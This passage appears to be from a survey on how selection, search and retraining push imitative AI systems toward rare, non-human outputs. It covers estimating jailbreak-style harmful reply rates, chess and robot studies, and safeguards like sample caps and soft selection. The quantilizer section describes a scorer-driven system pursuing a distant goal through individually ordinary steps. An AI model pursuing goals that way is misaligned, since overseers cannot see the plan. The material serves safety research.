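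So a uniform error cannot explain most of the rise for the weaker models, but it could explain all of it for Olmo-3-7B. An uneven error is harder to rule out, because one model's style might mislead the judge more often, for example if its replies seem to comply but contain nothing useful. Reading the flagged replies would settle the matter for Olmo-3-7B, the most doubtful case, and is practical because that model had only about 56 flagged requests.

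Brown and colleagues did this kind of reading for mathematics. They checked by hand 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had reached the listed answer to a grade-school problem, to see whether the reasoning was valid:

| How often the model reached the listed answer | Solutions read | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% of samples | 15 | 11 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 |
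| 75–100% | 30 | 30 |

Three of the four failures in the top row came from one problem whose listed answer was wrong. The numbers are small, but false successes were most common where successes were rarest. This is expected because checking errors that occur at a fixed rate make up a larger share of apparent successes when there are few real ones. If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 samples and the judge errs once in 10,000, about ten of every eleven flags are false.

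Automatic tests of computer code can give inconsistent results on the same program. Brown and colleagues found such tests in 11.3% of the problems in one collection of software repairs. Repeated sampling gives faulty programs more chances to pass these tests by luck.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Behaviors much rarer than one in 10,000 still matter at scale. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behavior that occurs once in a million replies would appear about 2,500 times a day without any selection. If every reply were the best of 1,000 samples and the scorer favored the behavior, the count would rise to about 2.5 million. Such rare behaviors are hard to measure by plain sampling. Liu and colleagues estimate that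 measuring a probability of one in 100,000 reliably takes around a million samples.

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how often a rare behavior occurs. It draws from a different distribution, in which the behavior is common, and then corrects for the difference. Suppose the imitator writes thank-you notes to an aunt and insults her in one note out of a million. Seeing 100 insults would take about 100 million notes. Suppose a second model insults her in one note out of ten, and each insulting note is 100,000 times as likely under the second model as under the imitator. Among 1,000 of the second model's notes, about 100 are insulting. Counting each of these as 1/100,000 of a note gives 0.001 insulting notes out of 1,000, or one in a million, which is the imitator's rate.

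Each sample that shows the behavior is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second model. The estimates are correct on average for any second model that can produce every relevant output, but some choices make them much noisier. If half the imitator's insults are sarcastic and the second model hardly ever writes sarcasm, most estimates will be about half the true rate. Very rarely, a sarcastic note will appear with an enormous weight and push the estimate far too high.

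Angell and colleagues report that their version matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison covers only requests for which plain sampling had found harmful replies. Plain sampling is also imprecise at these rates, since ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Some of the paper's other estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too low for plain sampling to confirm.

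Liu and colleagues avoid the second model. Their program pauses with a batch of texts partly written and groups those that seem about equally likely to end in the rare behavior. It then copies the texts that seem more likely to end that way and drops some of the others. If it continues one unfinished text as 100 copies, each copy carries a hundredth of the original weight, so the final estimate is still correct on average. Poor guesses about which texts to copy make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. Researchers can also reuse the samples with a new definition of the behavior, which would help if someone later corrected the judge.

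Of these studies, the one by Dorman and colleagues comes closest to testing a pure imitator. They examined TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters trained only to continue simple children's stories, and asked how often it writes something very hard to read. They measured readability with a standard formula, which avoids the false positives a judge could produce. Their program starts from a finished story, rewrites it from a random point onward, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favors unusual readability scores. It then corrects for this bias as in importance sampling. But a language model wrote the training stories, so even here the demonstrator was not a person.

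All these methods estimate the probability of a behavior that someone has already defined and can recognize, such as writing blank pages or unreadable sentences. They cannot estimate the total probability of everything no human would write, because nobody has a test for that.

### Varying the query instead of the sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often random inputs lead to a rare output when the model's choices are fixed. They used three small language models that always took the most probable next token. They chose target tokens that came up for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and established the true rates by running about four billion inputs. They then tested estimation methods that were each limited to 65,536 runs.

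Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity did worse but still beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find examples of the rare output, which can be impossible. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles an input into a code. Searching for an input that produces a particular code is hopeless, but we can estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random.

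*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and replies, so it also works on models whose internals are secret. The method estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones, moving in stages toward more severe replies. The researchers measured replies that ran past 20,000 tokens and replies that became almost entirely repetitive. These behaviors are less human-like than harmful text, because hardly anyone would answer a confusing message with 20,000 tokens of repetition.

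Across ten openly available models given the same artificial prompts, the estimated rate of runaway replies ranged from 0.13% to 100%. Changing the distribution of prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as controlled comparisons, not as rates that ordinary users would see. A scorer can also reject these behaviors easily, as it can blank pages.

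### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues use a small set of queries to predict the highest elicitation probability, p, in a much larger set. They take the ten highest values in the small set and assume that −log p falls as a power of the number of queries. For example, if the highest probability is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000, −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability should be about 0.6% among 10,000 queries and 2% among 100,000.

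They tested this on two versions of the chatbot Claude and the two corresponding base models, using automatically written requests for dangerous information. In most tests they calculated the probability of one fixed text directly from the model, which requires no sampling and avoids errors by a judge. When they used 900 queries to forecast the maximum over 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true maximum 86% of the time. Across all settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time.

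The average error across settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% hit rate and the factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, the misses must have averaged at least 3.5 powers of ten. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true maximum more often, 72% of the time compared with 34%.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would have an elicitation probability above one half.

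All these tests extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, and the new queries come from the same source as the old ones. The forecasts also cover growth in the number of queries, whereas best-of-n increases the number of samples per query. But the two numbers interact, because selection does the most damage on the worst queries.

Suppose a behavior occurs in one reply out of a million on average, and the scorer always prefers it. If every query is equally likely to produce it, best-of-1,000 returns the behavior about 0.1% of the time. If instead one query in 1,000 produces it in one sample out of 1,000 and the other queries never do, best-of-1,000 returns the behavior 63% of the time on that query and never on the rest. The overall rate is lower, at 0.06%, but a developer who tested 100 queries would miss the one that produces the behavior nine times out of ten.

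## Choosing at every step and retraining on what was chosen

So far, the friend has chosen among complete thank-you notes, but many systems choose more often. A chess program selects a move every turn, a robot selects its next motion many times during a task, and developers train new models on outputs they selected from old ones. The limit of n on the density ratio applies to each selection separately, so the limits multiply over repeated selections.

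### How the limits multiply

Suppose the imitator writes a 30-sentence letter and offers two versions of each sentence. The friend picks the warmer version, and the imitator continues from there. Each choice makes a sentence at most twice as likely, so a complete letter can become up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as likely. If the friend instead chose between two complete letters, the imitator would still write 60 sentences, but no letter could become more than twice as likely.

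How much of this increase occurs in practice depends on the letters. If half the woman's sentences were warm, whatever came before them, about one in a billion of her 30-sentence letters would be warm in every sentence.

| Method | Sentences drawn | Largest possible density ratio | Chance that all 30 sentences are warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 30 | 1 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| Warmer of two complete letters | 60 | 2 | 1 in 540 million |
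| Warmer of two versions of each sentence | 60 | 1.1 billion | 1 in 5,600 |
| Warmest of ten versions of each sentence | 300 | 10³⁰ | 97% |

In the last row, nearly every letter is one she would almost never write, even though every sentence is of a kind she writes half the time.

KL divergence adds up across sentences instead of multiplying. If the friend never ranks two versions equally, choosing the better of two adds 0.19 nats per sentence, or 5.8 nats over the letter. Choosing the best of about 900 complete letters gives the same divergence, but it can make a letter at most about 900 times as likely. A developer who measured only the divergence could not distinguish between the two methods.

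The compounding can be weaker when the steps depend on one another. If the woman's mood made all 30 sentences warm or all 30 plain, the first choice would determine the rest, and picking the warmer of two versions at every step would do no more than picking the warmer of two letters. But dependence can also strengthen the effect of selection, as it did for the silent teacher, because after several odd steps an imitator predicts more of them.

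### Plans made of ordinary steps

In online discussions of quantilizers, several people have argued that steps which each look human can add up to an inhuman plan. Choosing an action from the top 1% a hundred times in a row can make a sequence up to 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as it was under the imitator, while choosing a whole plan from the top 1% of plans can make it at most 100 times as likely. If the scorer rates each action by how well it serves some distant goal, the system could pursue that goal as no human would, through a series of actions that each look ordinary.

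The proposed remedy is to select among whole long-term policies, which restores the single limit. But the system then improves much less, as the second row of the table shows. Someone also has to predict how each policy would turn out, because nobody can try several policies over the same year and then choose the best.

Another reply is that the danger depends on what the scorer evaluates. Suppose a chess program searches for a few moves that lead to a position its user would judge good but would need luck to reach, and repeats this until the game ends. It plays much better than the user, yet it never pursues a goal further away than the next position the user can judge. The objection is that this relies entirely on the user's judgment. If the program evaluates positions more accurately than the user does, it could reach ones the user misjudges.

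Some participants also doubt that the limit is worth restoring. People want superhuman help with problems such as curing cancer, and a system that does only what is likely can't produce something very unlikely. Such a task may require plans outside the human range, but then the quantilizer's guarantee no longer applies.

### Adding search to a human-like chess player

Games provide the most direct evidence on whether repeated selection keeps behavior human-like, because researchers know which move a person played in each position. They can count how often a program picks the same move, which measures its agreement with particular people and not just the quality of its play.

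*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, nine networks that imitate chess players at different levels. Each learned from 12 million games on the website Lichess, where ratings average about 1,500. The networks cover players rated from 1,100 to just under 2,000. The best one picked the human's move 52.9% of the time without looking ahead. Stockfish, a leading chess engine built to win, picked it at most 41% of the time, and restricting its search to make it weaker did not make its play more human-like.

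The experimenters then gave Maia a small amount of tree search. In this method, the program follows a line of play to a position it has not examined, where a network estimates who will win. It repeats this many times and finally plays the move it tried most often. At each turn along the way, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the estimated result of move a, P(a) is the imitator's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. Searching even ten lines of play lowered agreement with human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, and searching more lines did not change this.

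Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same Maia networks. They attribute the difference to the constant c, which the earlier study had set to a standard engine's value. Tree search approximately finds the best compromise between a good estimated result and a small KL divergence from the imitator, and c sets how much the divergence counts. The program stays near the imitator when c is large and plays the move with the best estimated result as c approaches zero.

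They searched 50 lines of play per move and tried several values of c:

| Imitator | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, players rated 1,100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia, players rated 1,500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia, players rated 1,900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go network, professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

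The standard error is about 0.1 points, so both the gains and the losses are real. Play became more human-like when the search stayed close to the imitator and less human-like when it was looser. The best setting was looser for stronger players, who presumably look further ahead themselves.

After adjusting the search results, Jacob and colleagues also found a lower log loss on human moves in both games, so the whole distribution of moves came closer to people's. Agreement on the most likely move doesn't show this, because it can improve while the other probabilities get worse. With some settings, the search won more than 90% of games against the imitator and still agreed with people more often than the imitator did. So strength and human-likeness need not conflict, at least when the imitator plays worse than the people it copies.

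In their experiments with Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, keeping play human-like required limiting the search to the imitator's likely actions and also respecting how often the imitator chose each one. The program considered only up to 30 of the imitator's most likely actions for each player. Without a penalty for departing from the imitator's probabilities, it scored well but predicted human moves poorly. With a suitable penalty, it predicted them as accurately as the imitator did and still scored 1.4 times as high.

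The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports a similar result for the cooperative card game Hanabi. Its developers trained an imitator on more than 100,000 two-player games, then trained it further by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They found that the retrained player stayed human-like and performed better than the original imitator.

### When search corrects the imitator

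Search can bring an imitator closer to its demonstrators by removing errors they would not make. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built a chess imitator called Allie from 91 million Lichess games. Allie also predicts how long a person would think about each move, and one version searches longer where a person would think longer.

Overall, search raised Allie's agreement with human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the gain came from players rated 2,300 and above. The difference was much larger in the 7,483 live games the experimenters collected. Against opponents rated around 2,500, Allie played like someone rated 2,136 without search and 2,528 with it. Without search, it sometimes lost pieces in ways that strong players do not. Such mistakes barely affect average agreement, but a single one can lose a game. An imitator that makes a serious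 mistake in one move out of 100 will make at least one such mistake in about a third of its 40-move games.

Allie also shows the simplest kind of tail error. Lichess blocks illegal moves, so a perfect imitator would never choose one. Allie gives illegal moves a total probability of 0.2%, which Zhang and colleagues call vanishingly small. Over 40 moves, however, a player who drew from the raw distribution would have a nearly 8% chance of trying at least one. Checking moves against the rules removes all of these errors and makes the play more human.

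Improving the imitator can help more than adding search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which matched human moves 57.1% of the time on Allie's test positions without searching and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. Search may therefore have helped older systems partly by making up for faults that better training can remove.

For the strongest players, search still seems to add something that imitation lacks. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves and evaluates each with a chess engine. A small network then learns from human games how to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using these evaluations. In fast games by players rated above 3,000, this raised agreement with the human moves from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement was greatest where Maia-3's most probable move was a tactical mistake that the human avoided.

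To check that the engine was responsible, Carlson trained two versions on the same games, one with the evaluations and one without. The evaluations lowered the log loss by 9.6% for players above 3,000 and by 2.3% for those between 2,800 and 2,900. Most positions from players below 2,800 came without evaluations, so the small gains there are weak evidence about whether search would help. In a similar but more informative experiment with Go, search lowered the loss by about 2% for professionals but made almost no difference for amateurs. The benefit was about as large for professional games from 2014 and 2015 as for recent ones, so professionals' study of modern Go programs cannot explain it.

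Matilda uses the engine's evaluations to help predict what a strong player would work out, whereas ordinary best-of-n would simply play the move with the best evaluation. These results show that a scorer can make selection more human-like when its scores resemble the demonstrators' own judgments.

Carlson's data also support the worry that higher standards change who the likely author is. Before the data were cleaned, accounts run by chess engines or flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied between 76% and 98% of the positions collected at ratings above 3,000. There were almost no such accounts among club players. An imitator trained on the raw data and asked to play at a rating above 3,000 would mostly be imitating machines.

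### When two measures disagree

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted an earlier Maia model to 16 individual chess champions. Tree search lowered the average agreement with the champions' moves from 45.5% to 26.3%, but it brought the overall mix of moves closer to theirs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1, fell from 0.141 to 0.101. Two sets of games by the same champion differed by only 0.046.

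Both results can be right in principle. A program might play each kind of move about as often as a champion does but in the wrong positions, so it would still predict the champion's next move poorly. But the second measure is coarse, since it sorts moves into a grid of 225 cells, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may have smoothed the distribution without capturing anyone's style. The comparison also favors search because the version without it always played its most likely move, which makes its play less varied than a person's. The 19-point loss of agreement is the more reliable result, although Jacob and colleagues' gains at similar settings suggest that the loss depends on details of the search.

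Always playing the most likely move is a kind of repeated selection. Each move is ordinary, but the consistency is not human-like: if people choose the most likely move 52% of the time at every turn, only about one in 230 billion would choose it 40 times in a row. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the players they were trained to imitate when they stick closely to their most likely moves. Different people make different mistakes, so the most common move is often better than a typical player's.

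### Robots that choose every few steps

The robot in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, the study described earlier, also chose repeatedly. It carried out each chosen action for five control steps before choosing again, so a 200-step attempt could include 40 selections. With 75 candidates each time, a sequence of actions could in theory become 75⁴⁰ (about 10⁷⁵) times as likely as without selection.

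The experimenters scored candidates by simulating the next five steps. They compared an accurate simulation with three flawed ones, which either misjudged where objects were or made the arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The table gives averages over 60 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each task for each scorer:

| Scorer | Candidates | Tasks completed safely | Attempts that broke a safety rule |
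|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate simulation | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Flawed simulations, always taking the top score | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Even flawed selection helped a little on average, but some groups of tasks went badly. In one group involving simulated human hands, increasing the candidates from 30 to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. When the task was to hand over a soda, completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. The experimenters chose these cases because they showed the problem clearly, and each soda figure comes from only ten attempts.

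A separate test shows how more candidates can do harm. The experimenters returned to saved decisions and considered only candidates that the scorer predicted to be safe. The highest-scoring candidate was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when there were five candidates, and in 161 when there were 75. Discarding every action that the scorer predicted to be dangerous could not prevent these errors, because the scorer had wrongly predicted that these actions were safe.

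The study measured safety and success, not resemblance to human demonstrations. It also shows that the worst case can be far from the average. A possible density ratio of 10⁷⁵ would permit almost any behavior, but the robot's rate of violations hardly changed. Its candidates were all short continuations of what it would have done anyway, and it observed the scene again after every five steps, which gave it a chance to recover.

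### Retraining on selected samples

Developers can also repeat selection by retraining the model on the outputs they select. Suppose that in each round they draw four outputs for each query, keep the best one, and train the model to imitate the outputs they kept. If the retrained model copied the distribution of those outputs perfectly, each round could make an output up to four times as likely. Ten rounds could make it up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely.

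If the scorer doesn't change and there are no ties, ten such rounds are exactly equivalent to best-of-1,048,576. After one round, the share of outputs below rank u is u⁴, because all four samples must fall below it. A second round raises this to the fourth power, giving u¹⁶, the same as best-of-16. So a developer who never compares more than four outputs can select as strongly as someone who compares a million. An error that the original imitator made once in a million outputs, and that the scorer ranks highest, would then appear in 65% of outputs.

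Real retraining differs from this calculation in two ways. First, developers collect a limited number of samples, and an output that isn't among them can't be chosen. If they draw 10,000 outputs per round, a one-in-a-million error will usually be missing from the first round, and the retrained model may stop producing it. Second, each retrained model is a new imitator with errors of its own. If a flaw enters with probability one in 10,000 after the fifth round and the scorer rates it highly, the five remaining rounds can raise it to about 10%. The original imitator may never have made that error, so its probabilities don't limit how common the error can become.

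### Whether training only sharpens the base model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works in a similar way. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only sharpens it, so that it does reliably what the base model could already do in some of its samples.

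The dispute matters here because, if training only sharpens a model, ordinary best-of-n sampling from the base model could still match it. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is right. The trained models solved more problems with one sample, but the base models solved more when k was large. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Training on the outputs of a stronger model, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

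A later experiment on a model with 14 billion parameters found the same crossing on a small scale. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and the pass rates for four to 16 samples by about 4.8 points, but the base model solved more problems with 64 samples. *What Broke & Why* calls this result decisive, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one training run in an experiment that cost about three dollars. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that, across the benchmarks they tested, more questions lost a correct solution after reinforcement learning than gained one.

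*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) replies that such totals hide real gains. A fair number of the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Other problems became unsolvable at the same time, and these losses increasingly canceled the gains. When the experimenters restricted training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

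The first of these findings is weaker than it looks, because some of the newly solvable problems may reflect luck. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of its samples has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If it then makes another 256 attempts without any training, it has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. The second finding avoids this difficulty because it compares totals for the trained and untrained models.

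Other work tries to explain why both sides find support. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), models rely heavily on features they already have, so training improves performance on easy problems much more than on hard ones. Training on hard problems can let a model solve new problems, but it also makes the model forget how to solve some easy ones. The gains show up in pass@k when the model forgets little, as on unfamiliar kinds of task. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond the base model's abilities if it uses a suitable sequence of problems.

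The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that training cannot produce an output whose initial probability is exactly zero. This is true but rules out little, since a language model gives every string some probability. The survey also describes ProRL, a longer training program that kept extending what a model could solve in some difficult programming tasks but leveled off in others. It suggests that many apparent conflicts between findings come from differences in how well the base model already suits the task.

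Much of the disagreement is therefore about how rare a solution must be in the base model's samples before producing it reliably counts as a new ability. If training raises a solution's frequency from one sample in 1,000 to one in two, someone who would draw 10,000 samples from the base model would call that sharpening, while someone who would draw 100 would call it a new ability. The density ratio, which is 500 in this case, is more useful for judging human-likeness. If training mostly makes changes of that size, its results resemble those of moderate best-of-n. If it gradually reaches solutions that the base model would produce once in a trillion samples, the base model's record is little help in predicting what the trained model will do. In either case, these studies check only whether the answers are right, so they don't show whether the solutions are human-like.

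### Coverage and moving the anchor

Two theoretical papers describe what selection or training needs from a base model to succeed. Chen and colleagues define a coverage profile, the share of a demonstrator's outputs that are at least N times less likely under the imitator than under the demonstrator. Roughly speaking, best-of-n succeeds when this share is small for N close to the number of samples. They prove that next-word prediction can achieve good coverage faster than it achieves a small KL divergence, and without the length penalty that makes KL divergence so large for long texts. This helps explain why selection works so well on imperfect imitators. But coverage doesn't measure how much non-human output the imitator adds.

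In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask whether reinforcement learning makes equally good use of the base model. They measure coverage by the expected number of samples needed to find an optimal answer, averaged over queries. If this average is C, best-of-n misses the optimal answer with probability at most C/n. When C is 6, 600 samples keep the failure rate to at most 1%.

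REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method from which popular methods descend, has no such guarantee. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which C starts at no more than 6, but training makes the best answer exponentially rare before it recovers, which they call coverage collapse. The average reward rises throughout because the model is moving from bad answers to decent ones. Coverage collapse may be one reason trained models lose solutions that their base models could find, although a constructed example does not show how often this happens in practice.

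A KL penalty that ties the model to its base does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow much improvement also lets the best answer become very rare. It does help to change the anchor, the model that the penalty ties to, during training. The training program keeps the model close to its most recent version, lets it improve a little, and then makes the improved version the new anchor. Huang and colleagues prove that several methods of this kind learn efficiently, and they cite ProRL and DeepSeek's models as practical examples.

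Anchoring each stage to the previous version is good for learning but removes the protection that the anchor was supposed to provide. A model that stays close to its previous version at every stage can still end up arbitrarily far from the original imitator, just as ten rounds of best-of-4 can multiply a probability by about a million. The theory relies on this, since the model is meant to reach the highest possible reward eventually. Someone who wants the final behavior to stay human-like would have to keep measuring each new model's distance from the first model as well as from the previous one.

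### New to humans or unlike humans

Repeated selection can produce things that no person has produced before, but their novelty does not make them inhuman. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. The system looks for mathematical constructions by having a language model write short programs. Another program runs each one and scores the result. FunSearch then puts some of the best programs into the next prompt and asks the model for an improved version. It never retrains the model, so the selected programs affect later samples only through the prompts.

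One of its problems concerned cap sets, which can be explained with the card game Set. Each card has four features, each with three possible values, and players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in every feature. The largest collection of cards without such a triple has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians also look for the largest such collection when the cards have more features. For eight features, the largest known collection had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

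The result was new to humans, and the model would have been extremely unlikely to produce it if asked directly. Many rounds of selection let the model find it, because each prompt started from programs that earlier rounds had improved. But the winning program was short and readable, so mathematicians could study it to see how the construction worked. A person could have devised it, so it is humanly possible in the sense defined at the beginning. The search was less typical of people, since no mathematician writes and tests around a million programs for one problem.

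Novelty is therefore a poor test of whether selected behavior is still human-like. Every theorem was new when someone first proved it, and proving it was still human behavior. Silence is familiar to everyone, but the teacher who answers every remark with silence is unlike almost all the people an imitator could have learned from.

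## Ways to limit selection and what they guarantee

Most safeguards against non-human output limit the selection step, which is easy to change and measure. They guarantee closeness to the imitator's behavior, so they don't correct the imitator's own errors. Other proposals change the imitator or compare it with other models, and one of these, in theory, restores a guarantee of closeness to human behavior.

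### Capping the number of samples

The simplest safeguard is to draw fewer samples. If an error occurs in a share m of the imitator's samples, best-of-n returns it with probability at most nm under any scoring rule. Drawing at most r/m samples therefore keeps the risk at or below r. For an error rate of one in a million and a tolerated risk of one in 1,000, the limit is 1,000 samples.

The error rate m is unknown, but a tester who reads K samples and finds no errors can conclude that m is probably below 3/K. For an accepted risk r, this caps the number of samples to choose among at rK/3. Justifying best-of-100 at a risk of 1% therefore requires reading 30,000 samples and finding no errors.

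The tester can read far fewer samples by testing one particular scorer. Running best-of-100 with that scorer 300 times also takes 30,000 samples, but the tester reads only the 300 winners. If none of them is an error, the error rate among winners is probably below 1%. This result applies only to that scorer, so a developer who replaces the reward model has to repeat the test.

Both tests assume that the tester can recognize an error and that later queries resemble the tested ones. Repeated selection also requires a stricter cap. If a robot makes 40 selections per task and is allowed to fail in at most 1% of tasks, the risk per selection can be at most 0.025%, and the test needs 40 times as many samples.

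Test results don't justify using a larger n than the one tested, because an error too rare to appear in the test can still be selected when there are more samples. Gui and colleagues therefore advise developers never to extrapolate a rising accuracy curve beyond the size of their pool.

They also tried setting the cap from data for their 65 combinations of scorer and task. On half of each dataset, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were less accurate than average. If so, they chose the cap that worked best on that half and tested it on the other half. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests. A cap clearly improved accuracy in nine of them, eight of which involved programming.

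On average, the caps raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32. The gain was 9.2 points in the six combinations where the top answers were worse than average. Where the check found no problem, n stayed at 32, so accuracy was unchanged. But the procedure needs an answer key. Using it to keep output human-like would require someone to judge whether a person might have written each top-ranked sample.

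### Choosing less greedily

Another approach is to draw many samples but not always take the highest-scoring one. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n samples at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score). At β = 0 the scores have no influence, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if scores run from 0 to S, the KL divergence from the imitator is at most

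log [ n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−βS)) ].

The expression inside the logarithm also limits the density ratio of every output. A sample with the top score has weight e^(βS), and the other n − 1 samples each have weight at least 1, so its chance of being chosen is at most e^(βS)/(e^(βS) + n − 1). The density ratio is at most n times that bound. With S = 1 and β = 3, the limit on the ratio is 6.9 for ten samples and 16.9 for 100, and it never exceeds e³, or about 20. An error that the imitator makes once in a million samples then appears at most about 20 times in a million outputs, however many samples the program draws for each output.

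Aminian and colleagues tested the method on a language model with one billion parameters, using questions designed to expose unsafe behavior. They used another language model's judgments as the measure of true quality. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline.

The reason their theory gives is that the bound for best-of-n depends on the scorer's largest error on any output, while the bound for the soft version depends on an average that gives large errors extra weight. However, comparing two upper bounds doesn't establish which method performs better. If the scorer is perfect, softening only lowers quality. In Gui and colleagues' data, a soft rule based on ranks gained about as much as the caps did, 0.68 points overall and 9.2 in the six problem cases.

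A blunter method is to discard the top of the ranking. Suppose the friend ranks 1,000 thank-you notes, each with a 1% chance of describing the invented holiday, and puts all the notes that do so first. If the developer discards the top ten, a note about the invented holiday still ranks first about 42% of the time, because there are often more than ten. Discarding the top 20 reduces this to under 0.2%, and the winner is then almost always a joke. The developer therefore needs a good estimate of how far down the ranking the errors extend, and has to discard somewhat more than that.

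The main objection is that this also removes useful unusual outputs. If the scorer were a reliable proof checker and one sample in 1,000 contained a valid proof, discarding the top 20 would usually remove every proof. Softening has the same problem to a lesser degree. A brilliant output that occurs once in a million samples becomes at most 20 times as likely, so it stays rare however many samples are drawn.

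### Scoring with caution

Huang and colleagues, whose bound on best-of-n worsens as n grows, designed a rule that avoids this problem. It gives each output a density ratio of

(score − λ)/β,

or zero if the score is below λ. The designer chooses β, where a larger value means more caution, and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The program estimates λ from a batch of samples. It then goes through samples one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to its intended density ratio, and returns the first it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns a fresh sample.

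When scores run from 0 to 1, no density ratio can exceed 1 + 1/β, which is 11 when β = 0.1. Suppose the friend gives plain notes 0, jokes 0.5 and invented holidays 1. The next table compares the methods, with the last two rows assuming an unlimited number of samples:

| Method | Plain thanks | With a joke | Invented holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 34.9% | 55.6% | 9.6% |
| Best-of-100 | under 0.01% | 36.6% | 63.4% |
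| Soft best-of-n, β = 3 | 59.8% | 26.8% | 13.4% |
| Huang and colleagues' rule, β = 0.1 | 40.5% | 49.0% | 10.5% |

At these settings, the cautious rule returns more jokes and fewer invented holidays than soft best-of-n. It favors a holiday only about twice as strongly as a joke, while soft best-of-n's exponential weights favor it about 4.5 times as strongly. The cautious rule has the advantage that extra samples do no harm, but it does not beat a well-chosen n, since best-of-10 does slightly better than both.

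Huang and colleagues' rule can also beat best-of-n in the worst case, even with the best choice of n. Let ε again be the scorer's typical error and C the coverage coefficient, which is low when the imitator often produces what an expert would. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, their rule falls short of the expert by at most a constant times √C · ε. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.04 before multiplying by the constant, compared with about 0.2 for best-of-n at its best n. They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below 0.01 in this case.

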